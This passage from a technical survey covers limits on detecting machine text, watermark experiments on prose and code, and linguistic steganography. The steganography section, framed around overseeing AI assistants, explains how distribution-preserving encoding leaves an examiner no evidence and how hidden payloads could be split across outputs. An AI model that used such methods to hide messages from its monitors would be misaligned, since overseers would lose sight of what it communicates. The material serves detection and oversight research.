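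With δ = 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.95, the formula in the proof gives 369 samples. But the proof also assumes that the best detector reaches the ceiling of Sadasivan and colleagues, which is rarely true. Without that assumption, the same counting argument guarantees an AUROC of 0.95 only with about 600 samples or more.

A real test could need far fewer samples, depending on how the sources differ. The table compares two cases in which δ is 0.1 and each sample is a sentence.

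| Difference between machine and human sentences | Sentences for an AUROC of 0.95 | Sentences for 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of machine sentences are ones no human would write; the rest match human writing | 22 | 22 |
| A common feature appears in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones | 134 | 322 |

If δ falls to 0.01, the first case needs about ten times as many sentences and the second about 100 times as many. The amount of text needed for detection without a key therefore scales between 1/δ and 1/δ², the same range as for watermarking.

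The two groups' results are compatible because the groups measure TV on different amounts of text. Sadasivan and colleagues measure it on everything the detector receives, whereas δ is the TV for a single sample. In the 55% and 45% case, one sentence has a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC ceiling of 0.595. For 100 such sentences together, TV is about 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.95.

A teacher can't use either result to determine whether a particular essay is long enough. The ceiling depends on a distance that nobody can measure, and the detector in the theorem needs the exact probability of the text under both sources. In a survey that compares the two results, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) add that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. For example, a bot may publish thousands of posts,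 while a student may hand in only one essay.

### When sentences and texts are not independent

In the theorem, a sample is a sentence. Sentences in an essay share a topic, a style and often a prompt, so they aren't independent. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for texts made up of separate groups, such as passages on different topics, in which sentences depend on each other only within a group. Group j has c_j sentences and a dependence strength ρ_j between 0 and 1. The required number of samples becomes

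n = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)) + D/δ + √((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)) × D/δ)),

where D is the sum of (c_j − 1)ρ_j over all groups.

D grows with the length of the text, and the proof works only if D is less than nδ/2. For δ = 0.1 and groups of five sentences, ρ must be below about 0.06. Sentences on one topic could easily depend on each other more than that. The theorem would then guarantee nothing at any length, though detection may still be possible. Under Janga and Zhan's correction, moderate correlation between neighbouring scores raises the minimum length by a constant factor.

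Differences between writers are a harder problem, and both results ignore them by treating human writing as one distribution. Ghosal and colleagues criticise Sadasivan and colleagues for assuming a "monolithic" distribution, but the reply also draws every human sample from one source. Suppose machine text scores 0.2 points higher than human text on average, and individual writers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.1. About 2.3% of people then have averages above the machine's. Longer texts average out random variation between sentences but don't change anyone's style. A detector that catches half of machine texts will therefore still flag about 2.3% of writers, and with longer texts it will flag the same people more consistently.

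The same objection applies to several texts by one author, because they share that author's habits. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the human distribution in their bound can also represent one person's writing. A detector that compares new work with the same person's earlier writing avoids the problem, if enough earlier writing exists.

Machine text can also contain passages that a human might have written. In *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine texts in four datasets and found that some sentences in each dataset appeared in both. They suggest that stock phrases such as "Thank you for your letter" are typical. If a share α of a machine text is human-like, the main term in their sample requirement grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². A text that is half human-like therefore needs four times as many sentences,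 and one that is 80% human-like needs 25 times as many. The effect is the same as replacing δ with (1 − α)δ in the earlier theorem.

### Measuring how well a message is hidden

Researchers often introduce steganography with Gustavus Simmons's "prisoners' problem". Two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads, so they must hide the plan in ordinary-looking text. The warden must decide whether a letter comes from C, the distribution of normal letters, or S, the distribution of letters with hidden messages.

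Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log(C(x)/S(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. This number limits every test, just as TV does. For example, an examiner who never flags an innocent output must miss at least a share e^(−D) of the outputs with messages. If D is 0.1 nats for the whole output, that is 90% of them.

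Relative entropy is convenient because it adds up over tokens. If a model would normally choose between two words with equal probability, and a hiding method changes the probabilities to 57% and 43%, the relative entropy is about 0.01 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, as with a watermark of that strength, an ideal test needs about 460 tokens on average to reach the 4.6 nats required for a 1% false-positive rate. A test on exactly 460 tokens would catch roughly three quarters of the outputs with hidden messages at that false-positive rate, and catching 90% would take about 650 tokens.

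Some published methods are easier to detect than this example, and others are harder. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, used several methods to hide random 128-bit messages in GPT-2 text and measured each method's relative entropy per token. The table converts their figures to nats and adds the number of tokens an ideal test would need to gather 4.6 nats.

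| Method | Relative entropy per token | Tokens for 4.6 nats of evidence | Tokens for a 128-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor, unsorted version | 0.029 nats | 157 | 31 |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.0014 nats | 3,400 | 22 |
| ADG | 0.00011 nats | 41,500 | 27 |
| Discop, unsorted version | 0 | no length is enough | 55 |
| Range coding (Yan and Murawaki) | 0 | no length is enough | 22 |

Even with Meteor, the easiest of these methods to detect, the message is complete after 31 tokens, when an ideal examiner has gathered only about 0.9 nats. That examiner knows the model, the prompt and the hiding method. A real one would have less to work with. (The evidence from message-carrying text is strictly D(S‖C), with the roles of the two distributions exchanged, but the two values are nearly equal when the distortion is this small.)

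### The square-root law

A sender who uses an imperfect method can reduce the risk by hiding less in each output. If the method changes only one token in ten, and the examiner can't tell which, the average odds in the two-word example shift from 50:50 to 50.7:49.3. This shift is a tenth as large as it would be if the method changed every token, but the relative entropy is only a hundredth as large, because it grows with the square of the shift.

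Now suppose the sender wants to keep the total evidence at 0.1 nats. The method can use 100 tokens of a 1,000-token output, or 1,000 tokens of a 100,000-token output. The second output is 100 times longer, but the safe message is only ten times longer. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, calls this the square-root law: the amount of information a sender can hide safely grows with the square root of the space available. If the message grows faster than that, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists for long enough outputs. If it grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes close to useless.

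The law also covers many separate outputs. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, states that if a sender hides a message across n images, a message that grows in proportion to n will almost certainly expose the sender eventually. An examiner who can combine outputs therefore gains an advantage over a sender who keeps hiding the same amount in each one.

Several conditions must hold:

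- The method must distort the output. Without distortion, there is no evidence to accumulate.
- The proofs need a simple model of normal output. Ker's basic version uses independent symbols. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended it to Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*. Natural language has much longer dependencies.
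- The sender and receiver need a secret key at least proportional in length to the message, so that the examiner can't work out where the changes are.

Ker reports that detectors for hidden data in images followed the law in experiments. But *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) calls the law's assumptions fairly restrictive and notes that other models of steganography allow the safe message to grow in direct proportion to the output.

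### Perfect security

The main exception is a method that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The relative entropy is then zero, so a million tokens give the examiner no more evidence than one. Wang and Moulin showed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that such methods can still carry a positive amount of information per symbol, so the message can grow in proportion to the output.

Filler, Ker and Fridrich doubted that anyone would build a perfectly secure system for complex media such as photographs, because nobody knows their exact distribution. Language models remove this obstacle when the normal output is itself model text, because the software that draws the tokens has access to their exact probabilities. In the earlier example of eight equally likely adjectives, the software can encrypt the message so that its bits look like coin flips, then use each group of three bits to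 select an adjective, so all eight still appear equally often. Methods such as range coding preserve the tokens' normal frequencies when the probabilities are unequal.

These methods generate their random numbers from a short key, so in practice they guarantee only that no efficient program can find the message. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn introduced this computational definition of security in 2002 and proved that secure methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already relies on the assumption that such functions exist.

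The output must also appear where model text is normal. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021), which introduced ADG, separates the distortion caused by hiding a message from the gap between the model's text and natural text. A perfect hiding method removes only the distortion. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024) shows that the relative entropy between natural text and message-carrying text then equals the remaining gap. On a forum for human writers, an examiner could still flag the text as machine-made. This test doesn't help to oversee an AI assistant, because everyone expects its output to come from a model.

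The zero also applies only when outside software chooses the tokens and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model that hid a message through its own wording would change those probabilities. The examiner could use the change as evidence, but only if they knew what the probabilities would have been without the message.

### Entropy also limits the message

Predictable output limits the sender of a hidden message as well as the detector. If a model makes ten choices, each among four equally likely options, it can produce 4¹⁰ different outputs, or about a million. The receiver can distinguish at most that many messages, so the output carries at most 20 bits. More generally, a perfectly secure method can carry no more bits on average than the entropy of the output.

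The best methods come close to this limit. Yan and Murawaki's range coding hid 5.93 bits per token in text with an entropy of 5.93. The unsorted version of Discop hid only 2.31 bits per token in text with an entropy of 5.90. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), the capacity of this approach depends on the minimum entropy, which is calculated from the probability of the most likely token alone. If one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits but the minimum entropy is 0.15.

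A sender can exceed the limit by making unlikely choices, but these are easy to detect. To send one bit after "2 + 2 =", where the model writes "4" 99.9% of the time, the sender must write something else half the time. An examiner who knows the model's probabilities gains an average of 2.8 nats of evidence from that token. Two such bits provide 5.5 nats, more than the 4.6 needed for a false-positive rate of 1%.

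An overseer can therefore limit the size of a hidden message, even without being able to detect it, by reducing the number of free choices in the output. The table shows how much room for a message remains at different levels of entropy.

| Entropy per token | Most bits in a 50-token output | Tokens needed for a 128-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 72 | 89 |
| 0.1 nats | 7.2 | 887 |
| 0.01 nats | 0.7 | 8,872 |

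The protection this gives depends on what the sender needs to say. A single bit is enough for a yes or no, and 20 bits can select one of a million instructions that the sender and receiver agreed on in advance. Twenty bits can't hold a 128-bit encryption key, but the limit applies to each output separately, so seven outputs of 20 bits each could carry the whole key.

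## Experiments: watermarks in short prose

An ideal test for a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities needs about five tokens at a 1% false-positive rate if each token carries one nat of entropy. Practical tests on ordinary prose usually need between a few dozen and several hundred tokens, depending on the model, temperature, watermark strength and false-positive rate.

### Texts of 4 to 25 tokens

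Kirchenbauer and colleagues said their green-list watermark could be detected in as few as 25 tokens. At that length, a z-score of 4 requires at least 15 green tokens if the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, or 23 if it covers half. Only a strong watermark on open-ended text produces that many green tokens.

The z-score is unreliable on very short texts. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a text of six tokens, all green, has a z-score of 4.2. Under the bell curve, a score at least that high has a probability of about 1 in 90,000, but the true probability is (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. A threshold of z = 4 would therefore flag about eight times as many unmarked six-token texts as intended. For a green list, the tester can avoid this error by calculating the exact probability of each green-token count.

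Wang and Shang tested five watermarks on texts of 4 to 20 tokens. Two base models (models not trained to follow instructions), LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, generated the texts by continuing passages of news-style web text. The watermarks were a green list that stays the same for the whole text, the shared random sequence of Kuditipudi and colleagues, a scheme called Unbiased, and two versions of Wang and Shang's own method, which also draws random numbers from a shared sequence. The first version steps through the sequence in order. The second sometimes skips a step at random, so the same prompt can lead to a greater variety of texts.

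For most of the schemes, the researchers tested each text against the real key and 10,000 random ones. The p-value is roughly the share of random keys that fit the text at least as well as the real key. If the median p-value is 0.01, half of the marked texts are detected at a 1% false-positive rate. By median p-value, the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues and the version without skips did best, followed by the version with skips, the green list and Unbiased. When Wang and Shang instead measured power at a 1% false-positive rate, Unbiased came first, and the version with skips beat the one without. The p-values for Unbiased were upper bounds, which probably explains its low ranking by p-value. Results also differed between the two models, because Mistral-7B's output had less entropy.

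Using a shared random sequence weakens the test, especially for short texts. The tester has to search the sequence for the best-fitting stretch, and more starting points mean more chances of a coincidental match. With 256 starting points, the search can reduce the evidence by up to ln 256, or 5.5 nats, which is more than the 4.6 nats needed for a 1% false-positive rate. A long text can easily provide the extra evidence, but an eight-token text may not. When Wang and Shang kept the text at eight tokens and lengthened the sequence from 16 to 4,096 steps, the p-values rose as expected.

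### SynthID-Text: temperature, rounds and length

Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, measure predictability by the collision probability C, the chance that two tokens drawn from the model's probabilities are the same. Since identical candidates give an average g-value of 0.5 and different ones 0.75, the average in a round is

0.5C + 0.75(1 − C) = (3 − C)/4.

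When two tokens are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. When their probabilities are 90% and 10%, C is 0.82 and the average is 0.545.

This formula shows why temperature has a large effect. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so probabilities of 90% and 10% become 98.8% and 1.2%. The average g-value falls from 0.545 to 0.506, which is about 7.5 times closer to the unmarked average of 0.5. A test on the first round alone would therefore need about 56 times as much text.

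Additional rounds provide more evidence, but each uses up some of the entropy. With two equally likely tokens, the average g-value drops from 0.625 in the first round to 0.609 in the second. Omidi and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each, generated by Google's open model Gemma-7B in response to questions from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from an online forum. With one round, the test caught 4% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The detection rate rose to 88% with 28 rounds, then fell to 1% with 100 rounds, which is no better than chance. The last rounds are almost all noise, but a plain average gives them the same weight as the first. A learned Bayesian detector levelled off instead of declining.

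*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that each additional layer adds less evidence in all existing layered schemes that preserve the model's probabilities, and finds that weakening each layer improves detection. Reweighting the layers during testing may help less. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that a weighted average of g-values performs much like the plain average, especially at high temperatures.

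Omidi and colleagues also quote results from the original SynthID-Text experiments. At a 1% false-positive rate, SynthID-Text detected at best about 30% of watermarked texts of 50 tokens. It detected 85% of 400-token answers from Gemma-7B, compared with 73% for the best competing method. If every text had the same entropy and scores followed bell curves, a detection rate of 30% at 50 tokens would imply more than 99% at 400. The lower rate of 85% suggests that some answers are too predictable to detect even at 400 tokens, although the two experiments may also have used different settings.

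Omidi and colleagues measured a detection rate of 88% at 100 tokens, higher than the 85% they quote for 400. Their own test used a temperature of 1, but they give no temperature for the quoted figure, so a lower temperature there could explain the difference. Their threshold may also have been too lenient. Elsewhere in the paper, they use an average g-value of 0.515 as the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. For 100 tokens and 30 rounds, their formula gives a threshold of 0.521, and 0.515 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 5%.

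That formula assumes that average scores follow a bell curve, which Omidi and colleagues warn may not hold for short texts. Their 100-token texts passed a standard test of the assumption. For unmarked text, the approximation should hold at shorter lengths too, because 50 tokens with 30 rounds each give 1,500 independent zeros and ones. In marked text, the 30 values for a token all depend on the same few candidates, so the warning applies mainly to predictions of power.

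### The live test in Gemini

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on live traffic. They compared user feedback on nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from the watermark. The test didn't measure how well the detector works on these responses, many of which may have been short or factual.

Protecting text quality can make a watermark harder to detect. Using two candidates per match preserves only the probabilities of single tokens. To preserve the probability of a whole response, the software must also avoid reusing the same random numbers. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains that these numbers depend on the preceding tokens, of which Dathathri and colleagues used four. If the same four tokens have already appeared in the response, the software draws the next token without a watermark. This rarely matters in a short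 text, because few sequences of four tokens repeat. Stricter versions also prevent repetition across responses, but Dathathri and colleagues note that they can weaken detection.

Under the four-token rule, a tester who has only part of a response can't reconstruct the random numbers for the excerpt's first four tokens. This removes 1% of a 400-token excerpt but 20% of a 20-token one.

Commercial services often generate text faster by using speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to combine this with a watermark, one that keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow down the service, and another that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. A service that uses the second method may detect less of its watermarked text than the laboratory figures suggest.

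### Stronger marks for shorter texts

A watermark that changes the model's probabilities can be as strong as the operator wants, but strengthening it makes the writing worse. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *DMark*, using diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order, so the preceding token, which determines the green list, may still be blank. In one test, it was available only 67% of the time.

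DMark solves this in two ways. If the preceding token is missing, it uses the model's best guess instead. If the following token is already in place, it boosts tokens that would make that following token green. The tests used three open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered ELI5 questions and completed web passages. With 200 tokens, δ = 2 and half of the vocabulary green, DMark caught 92% to 99.5% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 50% to 71% for an ordinary green list. Part of the gain comes from a stronger mark, because a token that is green and also makes the following token green receives the boost twice.

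The researchers also varied text length on one of the models. Moderate settings were enough for texts of 50 to 150 tokens, but shorter texts needed δ of at least 5 for reliable detection. The table shows how such a boost affects 200-token answers to ELI5 questions when half of the vocabulary is green. The researchers calculated perplexity with another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Higher perplexity usually indicates worse writing.

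| Boost δ | Power at a 1% false-positive rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 99.2% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 15.2 |

The paper recommends a boost of δ = 2 and calls boosts of 5 or more impractical because they damage the text too much. It therefore offers no practical setting for texts under 50 tokens.

### Predictable answers and combined tests

The prompt also determines how much room a response has for a watermark. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, by Dara Bahri and John Wieting of Google DeepMind, contrasts the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a trail in California. Most answers to the question will use much the same words, while the haiku could be written in many ways.

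Training a model to follow instructions makes its answers more predictable. A base model imitates many writers, who would each phrase an answer differently. Further training rewards answers that people prefer, so the model concentrates its probability on fewer phrasings. This leaves less entropy for a watermark, even at the same temperature.

Bahri and Wieting had an instruction-trained version of Gemma-7B respond, at a temperature of 1, to 5,233 prompts for brainstorming, writing, general questions and summaries. They compared the first 100 tokens of each response with human answers to the same prompts. Detection is harder in this comparison than in one with random web text, because answers to the same prompt share many phrases. But they also prevented the model from stopping before 250 tokens, so it had to keep writing even when it would have answered in one sentence. This probably gave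 it more choices than a naturally short answer would have.

The researchers sorted the prompts into five equal groups by the estimated entropy of their responses. The watermark test was about ten percentage points less accurate on the lowest-entropy group than on the highest. A RoBERTa classifier, which they had trained on unmarked answers, performed about equally well on all five groups. They report that combining the two methods raised accuracy on the lowest-entropy group from 75% with the watermark alone to over 95%.

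The best combination was logistic regression, which adds the two scores with weights learned from a different set of prompts. The table shows accuracy over all prompts on test sets that were half human-written and half machine-written.

| Watermark | Watermark alone | RoBERTa alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
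| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2% | 82.2% | 98.2% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 61.0% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The watermark can't explain all of this gain. With δ = 0.5, the watermark test is only slightly better than guessing, yet the combined test is ten points more accurate than RoBERTa alone. If the two scores were independent and followed bell curves, the watermark would add less than one point. RoBERTa probably ranked the texts well but had a poorly placed threshold, because the researchers also set that threshold on other prompts. The combined fit would have corrected this. The rows with different boosts give a better idea of the watermark's contribution, with the combined error rate falling from 3.8% to 1.8% as δ rises from 0.5 to 3.

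Zero-shot detectors added less, even though some were more accurate on their own. Binoculars reached 93.1% alone and 96.8% with the Gumbel-max watermark. A simple log-likelihood score reached 91.7% alone and 96.8% with the watermark. Like the watermark, the log-likelihood score performs worse on low-entropy prompts, so it helps less where the watermark fails.

A combined test can also save computing time, because the tester can run the faster watermark test first and use the slower detector only on texts the watermark test doesn't flag. With the stronger watermarks, the first step usually settled 20% to 40% of cases. But the tester can no longer calculate the false-positive rate, as they can with the watermark test alone. After another model had paraphrased the marked texts, the watermark test was close to guessing, and most combinations did little better than the other detector alone.

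### Why the figures differ

The table below puts the main results on a common scale. Bahri and Wieting report accuracy, so their rows contain estimates that assume the scores of marked and human text follow bell curves of equal width.

| Watermark and model | Preserves probabilities | Temperature | Tokens | Power at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, quoted by Omidi and colleagues | yes | not given | 50 | about 30% at best |
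| SynthID-Text, Gemma-7B, tested by Omidi and colleagues | yes | 1 | 100 | up to 88% |
| SynthID-Text, Gemma-7B, quoted by Omidi and colleagues | yes | not given | 400 | 85% |
| Gumbel-max, instruction-trained Gemma-7B | yes | 1 | 100 | about 60% (estimate) |
| Green list with δ = 2, instruction-trained Gemma-7B | no | 1 | 100 | about 27% (estimate) |
| Green list with δ = 3, instruction-trained Gemma-7B | no | 1 | 100 | about 60% (estimate) |
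| Ordinary green list with δ = 2, diffusion models | no | 0 for two models, default for the third | 200 | 50% to 71% |
| DMark with δ = 2, diffusion models | no | 0 for two models, default for the third | 200 | 92% to 99.5% |

The same detector can look good or poor depending on the chosen false-positive rate. At 90.4% accuracy, the Gumbel-max test misclassifies roughly one text in ten. If only 1% of human texts may be flagged, it misses about 40% of marked ones. Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. On web passages from one of the diffusion models, the ordinary green list detected 71.2% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate but only 30.4% at 0.5%. If the scores followed bell curves, detection would drop only to about 62%. *DMark* sets its thresholds from unmarked samples, and with about 500 texts per dataset, two or three unusual ones determine the threshold at 0.5%.

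At a temperature of zero, only watermarks that change the probabilities, such as the green list, leave any evidence. Two of the diffusion models ran at this temperature. But a boost of δ = 2 can be too weak for a confident model, as it was for Gemma-7B.

The accuracy of the Gumbel-max test implies that marked text scores, on average, 2.6 standard deviations above unmarked text. A 100-token text would be expected to produce that score if about 52 tokens were even two-way choices and the other 48 were forced. At that rate, the test needs about 190 tokens for 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate. An ideal test needs only seven even choices, which would occur within about 14 tokens. This rough comparison ignores differences between prompts, but it suggests that the Gumbel-max test needs over ten times as much text as an ideal test.

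An ideal test would need 400 tokens to detect SynthID-Text only if the text's entropy were about 0.012 nats per token, close to that of the "4" after "2 + 2 =". Few answers to open questions are that predictable, so an ideal test could probably have detected most of the 15% that the test used missed at 400 tokens. Tests that give less weight to predictable tokens can recover some of the missed evidence, and they matter even more for code.

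## Experiments: code and other output with few free choices

Code is hard to watermark because it is often both short and predictable. A function may have only about 50 tokens, the programming language's grammar determines many of them, and one wrong token can break the program. The two main remedies researchers have tried are concentrating on the tokens for which the model had several plausible options and marking a whole function at once.

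### Free and forced tokens in a short function

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, illustrate the problem with a function that should return True only if every number in a list `l` is below a threshold `t`. A model might write:

```
for elem in l:
    if elem >= t:
        return False
return True
```

| Tokens | How free is the choice? |
|---|---|
| `for` | Partly free: a one-line version would also work |
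| `elem`, first use | Free: `x`, `n` or `num` would do |
| `elem`, second use | Forced: it must repeat the name |
| `in`, `l`, colons, indentation | Forced by the grammar and the task |
| `>=`, `t`, `False`, `True` | Almost forced: most alternatives give wrong answers |

Suppose the model is equally likely to write this loop or the one-line version `return all(elem < t for elem in l)`, and equally likely to pick any of four variable names. It then has eight equally likely answers, or 2.08 nats of entropy, less than half of the 4.6 nats that an ideal test needs at a 1% false-positive rate. The limit proved by Huang, Zhu and colleagues implies that no watermark that preserves the model's probabilities can flag more than 8% of these functions at that rate.

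Generated code shows the same pattern. Lee and colleagues looked at which tokens in Python functions had entropy above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the share of names among these tokens grew from 26% to 63%, and indentation almost disappeared. The share of keywords such as "for" and "return" grew from 12% to 20%, probably because keywords determine the structure of the program.

### Entropy in news, mathematics and code

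*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the average entropy per token on three tasks: continuing news articles from a web collection called C4, solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and writing short Python functions for MBPP+. Mathematics and code had lower entropy than news.

*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares news and code using "spike entropy", a measure that Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed for the green-list watermark. With half of the vocabulary green and a boost of δ = 2, a forced token scores about 0.57, an even choice between two tokens scores 0.72, and a choice among very many tokens scores close to 1. News text averaged 0.807 and code averaged 0.608, which is about the score for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%.

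The choices in code are also unevenly spread. Lu and colleagues fitted a distribution to their code data in which only about 24 of every 200 tokens had a spike entropy above 0.695, and most of the others left almost no choice.

### Marking and counting only uncertain tokens

Lee and colleagues' method, SWEET, applies the green-list watermark only where the next token is hard to predict. Before each token, the software calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities and boosts the green tokens only if the entropy is above a threshold. The tester later recalculates the entropies and computes the z-score from only the tokens above the threshold.

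Counting only the free tokens keeps the forced ones from adding noise to the score. If half of the vocabulary is green, a text in which 15 of 20 free tokens and 40 of 80 forced tokens are green has a z-score of 1 when all 100 tokens count and 2.2 when only the free ones do.

Leaving predictable tokens unwatermarked also protects the code from errors. In one case, the model's first choice after "return" was "sum", which was correct but on the red list. The ordinary green-list watermark pushed the model to write "mean" instead, which broke the function.

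The table shows results for StarCoder, an open code model, except on whole classes, where the results are for an instruction-trained version of it. The pass rate is the share of problems whose code passes its tests on the first attempt, or within five attempts for classes. Power is measured at a false-positive rate below 5%. For each benchmark, the researchers chose the settings that gave the best detection while lowering the pass rate by no more than roughly a tenth, so a single fixed setting would probably do worse.

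| Task | Pass rate, unmarked | Pass rate, green list | Power, green list | Pass rate, SWEET | Power, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP (Python) | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 (Python, data science) | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 29.4% | 25.9% | 60.4% | 26.2% | 81.7% |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 31.5% | 25.5% | 51.8% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
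| ClassEval (whole Python classes) | 14.0% | 12.0% | 84.0% | 13.0% | 92.0% |

On the three Python function tasks, SWEET more than doubled detection power at similar or better pass rates. Human solutions average 57 tokens on these tasks, about 100 on the C++ and Java tasks, and 352 on ClassEval, where both methods detected the most.

A stronger mark can raise detection further, but the code then passes its tests much less often. Reaching an AUROC of 0.9 on DS-1000 reduced the pass rate from 26.3% to 8.6% with the ordinary green list and to 18.8% with SWEET.

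Lee and colleagues also tested the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which preserves the model's probabilities. At the low temperature that programmers usually prefer for code, its power on the Python tasks was 4% to 9%, close to the 5% that guessing would give. Raising the temperature to 1 increased power to 33% to 43%, but the pass rate on HumanEval fell to 19.3%. The higher temperature caused this drop, since unmarked code at the same temperature passed only 18.3% of the time.

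### Weighting every token

SWEET treats all tokens above its threshold alike. The test of Lu and colleagues, called EWD, instead gives each token a weight W that grows with its spike entropy. It needs no change to how the operator marks the text. Its score is

z = (sum of W over green tokens − γ ΣW) / √(γ(1 − γ) ΣW²).

A forced token has a weight of zero, so it adds neither evidence nor noise. Lu and colleagues calculated miss rates for a 200-token text with the entropy distribution they had fitted to code. A threshold of z = 2 would miss 84% of marked texts if every token counted equally, 42% with SWEET's test and 33% with EWD. These estimates are cautious because they assume the lowest possible green share for each level of entropy.

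In experiments with StarCoder on MBPP, at a 1% false-positive rate, the ordinary test caught 11.5% of marked functions, SWEET's test caught 40.9% and EWD caught 56.7%. On HumanEval, the three tests caught 33.1%, 45.5% and 46.6%. The ordinary test caught 98.5% of marked news articles, but these were about 200 tokens long, so length explains part of the difference from code.

Entropy isn't a perfect guide to evidence. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99% and a green one appears instead, the watermark is a likely cause, yet EWD almost ignores the token because its entropy is low. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector*, use these surprises. Their test, BRWD, compares the probability of each token with and without the watermark. If green tokens together had a probability g before the boost, the scores are

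- δ − log(1 + (e^δ − 1)g) for a green token
- −log(1 + (e^δ − 1)g) for a red token.

With δ = 2 and g = 1%, a green token scores 1.94 nats and a red one −0.06. The researchers prove that no other test has higher power at the same false-positive rate. The proof assumes that innocent text comes from the same model without a watermark, which is only roughly true of human code.

The next table shows power at a 1% false-positive rate for text with an ordinary green-list watermark. StarCoder2-7B generated the code, and DeepSeekMath-7B generated the mathematics. "No prompt" means the tester used a generic prompt instead of the original.

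| Test | HumanEval | HumanEval, no prompt | MBPP | MBPP, no prompt | GSM8K | GSM8K, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count | 10.9% | 9.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| EWD | 44.5% | 24.6% | 35.1% | 17.1% | 52.6% | 11.6% |
| BRWD | 63.9% | 29.8% | 43.6% | 28.9% | 91.0% | 27.3% |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one or two unusual human solutions determine its 1% threshold. Detection also depends on which model writes the code. When Llama2-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote the HumanEval solutions, the ordinary count detected 58.8% of them and BRWD detected 98.0%. Llama2's code may have been less predictable, or its answers longer.

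### What the tester needs to know

SWEET, EWD and BRWD are slower than the ordinary green-list test because they need a model to estimate the probabilities of each token. Lu and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per text for the ordinary test and 0.08 seconds for EWD.

A smaller model can stand in for the one that generated the code when testing for a watermark. Lee and colleagues watermarked code from LLaMA2-13B and lost little detection performance when they tested it with LLaMA2-7B. They note that the two models had the same training data, so a less closely related stand-in might do worse.

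Losing the prompt hurts detection more, as the table shows. Without the task description, many forced tokens look like free choices, so the test gives weight to tokens that carry no mark. A teacher who set a programming exercise has the prompt, but someone scanning a public code repository usually doesn't. Huang, Su and colleagues found that the missing prompt matters less as the text gets longer, because the earlier code increasingly shows what the later code must do.

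### Splitting the vocabulary by rank

A random green list may exclude every sensible token. Park and colleagues' method, WaterMod, avoids this by sorting the vocabulary from the most to the least probable token and putting alternate ranks on opposite lists, so the top two tokens are always on different lists. A keyed random number then determines which list gets the boost. The list with the top token almost always gets it when entropy is low, but the other list gets it more often when entropy is high.

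The researchers tested the method on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with a boost of 1. They report AUROC but not power at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Watermark | AUROC, news (C4) | AUROC, mathematics (GSM8K) | AUROC, code (MBPP+) | Pass rate, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 29.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 27.8% |
| WaterMod | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 36.8% |

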